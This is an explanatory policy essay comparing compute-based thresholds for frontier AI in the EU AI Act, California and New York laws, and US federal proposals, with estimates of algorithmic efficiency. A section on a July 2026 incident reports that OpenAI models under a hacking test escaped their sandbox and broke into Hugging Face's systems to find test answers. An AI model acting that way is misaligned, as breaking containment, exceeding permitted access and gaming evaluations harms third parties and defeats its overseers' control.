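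A regulator can still know twelve developers individually, so the premise that few companies work at this scale is weaker but still holds. The presumption about capability has weakened more, because a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 uses a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known run and is unlikely to match the most advanced models unless its developer has been unusually efficient.

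### The dispute over updating the number

Criticism of the threshold began before the duties applied. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* described how efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the threshold, and discussed the prospects for qualitative criteria. Later that year, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief national governments in September on its plans to update it.

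By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi presents the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without losing legal predictability. Predictability is useful because developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which duties will apply. But the Act was supposed to avoid this kind of delay. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it do so by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a new legislative procedure.

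Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on what it is meant to track. In 2023 it was a little under half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Half of Grok 4's would be about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so keeping the threshold in the same position relative to the largest runs would mean raising it 25-fold. Keeping it at the same level of capability would mean lowering it, because better methods now produce more capability per operation. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, according to research cited by Pistillo and colleagues, three years of progress is equivalent to a 16-fold increase, and the threshold would fall to about 6 × 10^23. The two resulting thresholds differ by a factor of about 400.

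The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the threshold, since it refers to the most advanced models of the day. A higher threshold would also reduce the AI Office's workload. But it would exclude efficient models close to the frontier from the presumption, including open-weight ones, and critics of compute thresholds worry about those models most. Recital 111 gives no guidance on what to do when better algorithms justify a lower threshold and better hardware justifies a higher one.

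The threshold has not changed so far. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many other parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the regulation dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels the passages that the regulation amended, and none are in Article 51 or Article 52. That text still sets the threshold at 10^25, so no delegated act had changed it by then either. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), an announcement of 31 July, mentions no new threshold.

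### How far designation replaces the threshold

There is also no sign in official sources that the Commission has designated any model below 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Neither the July announcement nor the Commission's explanation of its new enforcement powers mentions a designation, though the Commission might have started a procedure without announcing it.

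One reason may be the AI Office's limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel has 60 experts, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began, so its alerts could hardly have led to a designation before then. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on general-purpose models, through which it might learn of a dangerous smaller model.

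Timing is a more basic problem than staff. The compute presumption can take effect during training, because the developer knows how large the run will be, whereas designation depends on evidence about a particular model. Two of the Annex XIII criteria count users, and a model has users only after release. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how early the Commission could act against a developer that had not notified it. A late designation can still change how the developer tests and protects a closed model, but copies of an open-weight model will already be in circulation.

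Even a well-staffed and fast AI Office could use designation to correct only some of the assumptions behind the threshold. Designation works well when the first premise, that compute tracks capability, fails. If an efficient model matches the best ones using 5 × 10^24 operations, the Commission can still designate it. But designation requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so the frontier remains the standard of comparison.

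The word "impact" offers a narrow way around this. Recital 111 would treat a model as presenting systemic risks if it had a significant effect on the European market because of its reach, even without high-impact capabilities. That could cover a mediocre model with millions of users. But the recital is in tension with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the Court of Justice may have to reconcile the two. Neither the recital nor the definition clearly covers a model that has few users and is less capable than the leading models, but could still help one of those users cause a catastrophe.

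The Act also assumes that older capabilities become less worrying. As the best models improve, a model that once matched them no longer does, even though its own capabilities have not changed. In its questions and answers, the Commission justifies this partly by "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". This is a form of the third premise, that the largest models reach dangerous abilities first and society has time to prepare before others catch up. If this premise is wrong, the Commission cannot correct the Act through designation, because it has to apply a definition that depends on the same premise.

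## American state laws and federal bills

The American state laws have no equivalent of the AI Act's rebuttal or designation procedures. In California, a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if and only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever evidence developers or officials have about its danger. A mistake in the trigger therefore remains until the legislature amends the law, and legislators have changed the trigger several times since 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that state and international rules agree fairly well on how to govern frontier AI but differ on what to govern.

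### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that used more than 10^26 operations of training compute and exceeded a minimum training cost. Draft texts from the California Legislature required the developer of a covered model to submit to an independent audit, send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents. The reporting duty extended to any derivative of the model that the developer controlled, even if the modification had taken little compute.

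Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models "could give the public a false sense of security". His argument resembles Hooker's objection that some models below a threshold will deserve an audit but not get one. It supports a wider trigger, or one based on something other than size. Yet Wiener's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

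The bills differ mainly in the duties they impose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no particular standard for managing it. A law that promises less also gives less false security, so the governor's two decisions do not flatly contradict each other. But Newsom evidently could accept a threshold that covered only the largest models if the law required little of their developers.

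### Who SB 53 covers and who it leaves out

SB 53 sorts developers by training compute and then by revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

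If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments in each model report. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months.

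Earlier in 2025, the bill defined a large developer by compute alone, until the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the minimum had risen to $500 million. Other amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology makes annual, nonbinding recommendations to the legislature. In its September analysis, the committee said these changes addressed opponents' concerns and did not attribute them to any new evidence about which models are dangerous.

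Under the revenue test, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing could train the largest model in the world without ever having to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. A legislature can sensibly use revenue to judge whether a company can afford to comply, but revenue has no bearing on what the company's model can do.

Even within a single company, a frontier developer's duties apply to its models above the compute threshold. The act only encourages the developer to report incidents involving its smaller models. A developer that released one model above the threshold and five below it would have to publish a report only on the model above it.

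The act may not cover companies that modify someone else's model with little compute. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 to remove its safety training. The act counts fine-tuning compute together with the compute from the original training run, so the modified version is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and this company has used a ten-thousandth of that amount. On the more natural reading, then, no frontier developer is responsible for the change. The European one-third rule is also weak in this case, but it leaves the Commission some room to judge how much a modification has altered the risk.

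SB 53 covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised tool such as MegaSyn falls outside this definition, however large it is. California has no equivalent of the lower biological threshold in President Biden's executive order.

### What finding (n) concedes

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) opens with the California Legislature's findings. Finding (k) calls for legislation that tracks the frontier and warns of serious harms from the most advanced systems, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It therefore gives both possible reasons for a high threshold, a belief that serious risk comes from frontier systems and a wish to spare small firms.

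Finding (n) qualifies the belief. It states that in the future, models from smaller firms or ones "that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The finding is better evidence for the frontier-concentration view than it first appears. By putting the danger from models behind the frontier in the future, the legislature implied that they did not pose a significant catastrophic risk in 2025. If it had chosen compute purely for convenience, it would have had no reason to imply this, and could have said that smaller models were also dangerous but harder to regulate. But if legislators had thought that danger came from scale itself, they would not have expected it to appear later in smaller companies' models. The most natural reading is that the legislature accepted the four premises for the time being but was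 unsure how long the third would hold.

A single sentence in the findings is weak evidence, because a finding imposes no duties and this one may have been included to console people who lost an argument over scope. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk supports the same reading. It excludes information that is already public, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A frontier developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a free open-weight model gives the same one. The drafters seem to have foreseen that other models might give such answers, although they put no duty on the developers of those models unless the models were also trained with more than 10^26 operations.

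It is unclear how California would know when "additional legislation" was needed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave society exposed. The act first makes companies produce evidence about risk, but only for models above the threshold. A developer could release a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations without having told the state anything.

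The Department of Technology's annual review is also unlikely to fill the gap, because the statute requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the frontier advanced while models with older abilities became cheap to train, the department could fully comply by recommending a higher threshold, which would put the models of concern in finding (n) even further outside the law.

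### New York's distillation clause

New York's definition of a frontier model was at first broader. Under the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if it cost more than $5 million, however few operations its own training used.

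Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in 2026, and she signed the amendments on 27 March. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the distillation clause and the cost test and added a definition taken almost word for word from California's law. New York now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

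Removing the cost test covers more of the very large models, while removing the distillation clause exempts the small ones. A cost test exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, that figure rises to 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. The original New York threshold would therefore have risen without any vote. Without the cost test, it stays at 10^26.

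The distillation clause would mostly have bound companies that were already big, because the duties in the 2025 act fell only on "large developers". According to Cooley, a company qualified only if it had spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model, and over $100 million in all. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's best model, and nothing else, would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would have stopped a leading laboratory from releasing a cheap distilled version of its flagship model and treating it as outside the law.

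Even so, the clause, unlike the rest of the act, rested on the idea that a large model can pass danger on to a small one, in which case the small model's own training compute is a poor guide to its risk. The clause was consistent with the premise that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest runs, since the parent had to be a frontier model, but not with the premise that they then spread slowly. It did not cover an efficient model that a company had trained from scratch with 10^25 operations, however capable that model was.

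The amended act no longer makes this distinction. Its definition counts the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate the student's training data. The EU counts at least the data generation, because Recital 111 includes synthetic data. The same student model's recorded training compute could therefore be several times higher under EU rules than under New York's.

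New York deleted the distillation clause while copying California's law, along with nearly everything else that California lacked. The same amendments dropped the annual independent audit and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, neither of which California has. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of what legislators believed about distillation, and they are unlikely to have decided that distilled models are safe. It is better evidence that they put matching the other large state ahead of covering distilled models. The resulting law assumes that risk lies in the largest training runs, whether or not the legislators believe this.

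| Bill or act | Compute threshold | Money tests | Models derived from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 | Minimum training cost | Incident reports also cover derivatives that the developer controls |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total |
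| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | More than 10^26 | Model cost above $100 million, plus a spending test for the developer | Covers models distilled from frontier models for more than $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 text | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |

The switch from spending to revenue also changes which companies have the heavier duties. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would have been a large developer under the 2025 text once it had spent $100 million on compute, but under the amended act it has only the lighter duties. New York, unlike California, also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, a public-private research partnership.

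New York went beyond California in one way that bears on the fourth premise, that regulators can identify the relevant developers in advance. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office also has broader power to make rules than any California agency. Cooley says the office could use this power to add reporting and publication requirements, but does not mention changes to the threshold.

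Illinois joined the other two states in July 2026 with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi treats SB 53 as the inspiration for the other two. If the Illinois definitions follow their models as closely as Morrison Foerster's description suggests, the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, reserves the heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue, and leaves out small and distilled models. A shared trigger simplifies compliance for companies, but it also means no state is trying out a wider one that the others could learn from.

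### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 California's law did not require a report on the kind of event its supporters had warned about. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

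According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods, and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

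KQED attributes the missing report to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident rather than to the compute threshold. The act requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", and most kinds of incident qualify only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The break-in seems to have fallen far short of the fifty casualties or billion dollars of damage that the act counts as catastrophic. According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, this gap came from a late amendment that narrowed several categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

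One category requires no injury and covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this deceptive behaviour, which is slightly narrower than KQED's statement that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that exploiting a software flaw counts as a "deceptive technique", which is far from obvious.

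The threshold would have mattered only if the models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI would then have had no duty to report even a lethal incident, although the act would have encouraged it to. The episode gives some support to the view that danger appears first at the frontier, because the models belonged to a leading developer and one was more capable than anything it had released. SB 53 was aimed at roughly the right company, but it failed because of how it defined an incident.

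### California's review of November 2026

Two months later, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare stronger rules. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security controls. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

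The Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The state's summary, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists several large changes. The state would take over setting baseline safety standards from the companies. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

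None of the listed recommendations redefines a frontier model or replaces 10^26 with another figure. Only the promise of baseline standards for "all AI developers" comes close to addressing scope. Taken literally, it would remove the compute threshold for at least the basic duties, and would be the additional legislation that finding (n) anticipated. But the same announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which requires some definition of powerful, and "all" may only mean all the companies that the law already covers. Ziosi lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation.

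SB 53 gives the formal review of the definitions, a separate exercise, to the Department of Technology, whose first report is due by 1 January 2027. The two reviews could easily reach different conclusions. A regulator with power to order shutdowns would have good reason to want a trigger that covered any model with dangerous abilities, while the department's statutory task is to keep up with the frontier. The shutdown power would also do little about open-weight models already in circulation.

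Expanded incident reporting would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the new definition included escapes that injured nobody. It would not cover a similar escape by a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations unless the legislature also changed who has to report.

### The federal proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. Under a bill like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the definition of "advanced" determines which developers must wait for permission and which can release at once. But public debate has mostly been about what regulators could do to a model once the law applied. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines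 its 'safety first' approach*, compares the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's draft on evaluators, court orders and the fate of state laws, but does not discuss how either selects the models it covers.

*Politico* published the leaked text of Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. This is the same as the European threshold and a tenth of the one in California and New York.

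David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the 10^27 associated with leading models, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. Large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so a law written by one of them would protect it from competition.

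By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that probably passed 10^25 operations. They came from only twelve companies, which is far from most of Silicon Valley, but that number could eventually grow as training gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at about $7 million in 2024. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it will fall to $3.5 million in 2026 and below $2 million in 2028, which many start-ups could pay. Sacks's complaint also has more force against this draft than it would against a threshold that only required developers to notify the government. Hashim reports that the draft requires outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, which would cost a small firm much more than notification.

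Anthropic's public defence of the draft did not explain why the threshold should be 10^25. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who said the text put into legislative language ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months. Cimino said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. According to Hashim, he also conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

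A better reply would start from efficiency. If a leading developer could advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, then 10^27 would be a poor marker of the frontier, and a federal threshold near it would exempt models that Sacks would presumably count as frontier models. This reply does not prove that 10^25 is the right number, and it does not address the point about cost. Congress could address cost by combining a low compute threshold with a revenue test like California's. That would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company whose efficient model turned out to be dangerous.

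Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out principles for legislation shortly before Sacks's November remarks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", which is hard to reconcile with the premise that only a few developers matter. If this description is accurate, a federal trigger probably cannot exclude all small companies without missing some powerful models.

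## How far capability still follows training compute

When David Sacks objected to a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, he associated leading models with 10^27. Outsiders could hardly check that figure, because large AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The thresholds in California and New York may therefore miss models that legislators meant to cover.

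The first premise, that compute tracks capability, can be true at any one moment and still fail over time. Larger training runs may produce each year's better models while the compute needed for any particular ability keeps falling. Statutory thresholds stay fixed for years, so how well they track capability depends largely on how fast that compute requirement falls.

### Compute needed for a fixed capability

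Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes efficiency gains as reductions in the compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. It calls the usual name for these gains, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer because they can also come from better data.

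Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A capability that first took C operations will, after t years, take

C / g^t

The table shows what it would take in 2026 to match a model trained in 2023 with 10^25 operations, about half the number Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The chip times use the European Commission's assumption that an Nvidia H100 runs at half its peak speed.

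| Yearly factor g | Reduction over three years | Operations needed in 2026 | Time on a single H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27-fold | about 4 × 10^23 | 208,000 hours |
| 6 | 216-fold | about 5 × 10^22 | 26,000 hours |
| 60 | 216,000-fold | about 5 × 10^19 | 26 hours |

These values of g cover the range of published estimates, which runs from 3 to 60 according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. As compute needs fall, governments must keep lowering a threshold, and training eventually fits on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett thinks regulation through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If g were 60, one data-centre chip could already train a model like the best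 of 2023 in just over a day, while if g were 3, it would still take 1,000 such chips about nine days.

### How Ho and colleagues arrive at sixfold

The central estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and they needed a measure of capability that lasts for years. A single benchmark does not, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and later models score close to 100 per cent on an easy one. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

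expected score = σ(s × (A − D))

where A is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, s a measure of how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then finds the values of A, D and s that best fit all the scores together. On the resulting scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Training compute plays no part in this step.

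Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

A = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed groups of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. Only three groups had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. They used that value to calculate b for frontier models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays constant, ln C can then fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

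The same figures indicate that larger runs contributed about as much to recent progress as better methods and data did. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data would have added 0.30 of that even if nobody had increased compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew fivefold a year, which implies a further 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27.

The weak point is k. Compute needs fall fivefold a year if k is estimated from the original Llama models, fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Including statistical error widens the range to between a factor of 1, meaning no progress, and a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. A figure often applied to the whole industry therefore rests on how a dozen models from one company respond to compute. Sixfold is a reasonable central guess,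 but a legislature should not base a schedule of threshold cuts on it.

### Why other estimates are lower or higher

Estimates of efficiency gains differ partly because researchers measure different things. Estimates near threefold a year mostly cover pretraining alone. Higher estimates compare finished models on benchmarks, so they include post-training improvements.

The size of the runs also matters. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut compute needs 12-fold over the period and better recipes had cut them 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the other estimates, but Patel and Han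 used tiny runs and tested the models on fairly easy questions.

Many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves almost no compute in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, is a real example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay sceptical of large estimates, notes that the Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced grows with scale.

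This makes the bottom row of the table the least credible. The formula assumes the same g at every scale, but a method that saves a lot of compute at 10^25 operations may save none at 10^19. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption because they lacked data to test it. A constant yearly factor probably exaggerates how soon a single chip could do the work of a 2023 data centre. It is less misleading for legislators' question of whether a model that once took several times 10^26 operations to train now takes fewer than 10^26.

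### Leaders and followers

The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures the yearly fall in the smallest amount of compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. One way of averaging the results gives nearly 60-fold a year, and the median is about 16-fold. The author's overall best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

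A critic replied that some of the baseline models, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. Followers could beat them easily, so the critic considered them weak evidence of how fast anyone could catch up with GPT or Claude. The author recalculated without the two models and still got 44-fold on average, with the median unchanged. Developers may also have trained later models more directly for the benchmarks, which would inflate the apparent gain. The author and the critic disagreed more about the method than about how quickly followers catch up. When they compared forecasts for one efficient Chinese model, the critic still expected the compute needed to match it to fall about 13-fold in a year.

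Followers, unlike leaders, know that a capability is possible, and they can use published methods and better public data or distil a stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out, so their sixfold figure describes followers less well than leaders. Both groups' rates of efficiency improvement matter for a legal threshold, because the leaders' rate determines whether the best models exceed it and the followers' rate determines how soon a capability that once required a regulated run becomes available without one.

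If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that took C operations drops below a threshold T after ln(C / T) / ln g years. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, another developer could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations after about 18 months. At sixfold a year it would take about 11 months, and at sixtyfold about 5. Grok 4 may have been trained inefficiently, so the true delay could be shorter.

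### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), two weeks after OpenAI had published its own. The article also revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same point on social media and added that people had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

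An earlier hint came in 2025, when Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25. Anthropic also said then that its future models would be much bigger. But according to the later disclosure, most of the 2026 models stayed below 10^26, although they are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4.

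According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is now a much worse indicator of what a model can do than its pretraining loss. Kaplan also suggests that, as AI research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it placed no limits on its own research.

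That would be difficult, going by Ho and colleagues' figures. A developer that held its compute constant would gain 0.30 units of capability a year while the frontier gained 0.55, so it would fall about five months further behind each year. Kaplan can be right only if methods are now improving faster than they did up to 2025, or if rivals' training runs are growing more slowly.

There is some evidence of faster improvement. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute alone could hardly explain this. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, compute would have to grow 5^7-fold a year, or about 78,000-fold, instead of fivefold. Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz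 (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in compute efficiency.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range of four to ten times for the faster fall in loss, but reports no equivalent acceleration in measures of capability. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so training on more text of that kind might improve the figure without an equal gain elsewhere.

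### What the disclosure leaves open

Anthropic has not named the models below 10^26 operations or given a figure for any of them. Because it said only "most", its strongest models could be above the threshold. "Some that advanced the frontier" could refer to models that led for a few weeks early in the year. The statement covers only released models, and by November Anthropic had an unreleased one that scored 186.3 on its index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2.

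The method of counting is only partly clear. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Neither statement, as reported, makes clear whether the figure also includes the compute that larger models used to write training text or to teach smaller models. European law would count at least the compute used to write the text, while Californian law apparently would not.

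Updates raise a similar problem. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then continues training it with another 4 × 10^25 and releases the result under a new version number. California law counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the company counted each stretch separately, it would report two runs below the threshold.

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, used the disclosure to revise an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models. The earlier estimate was 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The revised estimate assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, for which the usual formula gives 6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. A modest change in model size and a halving of tokens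 per parameter moved the estimate from above the Californian threshold to below it.

Nesov also changed an assumption about number formats. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but a simple count treats an operation in either format as one. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used and for how long, but not which number format, can therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of two. Participants in an earlier discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, also expected larger runs and had reasoned about models suited to pretraining with 10^27 operations.

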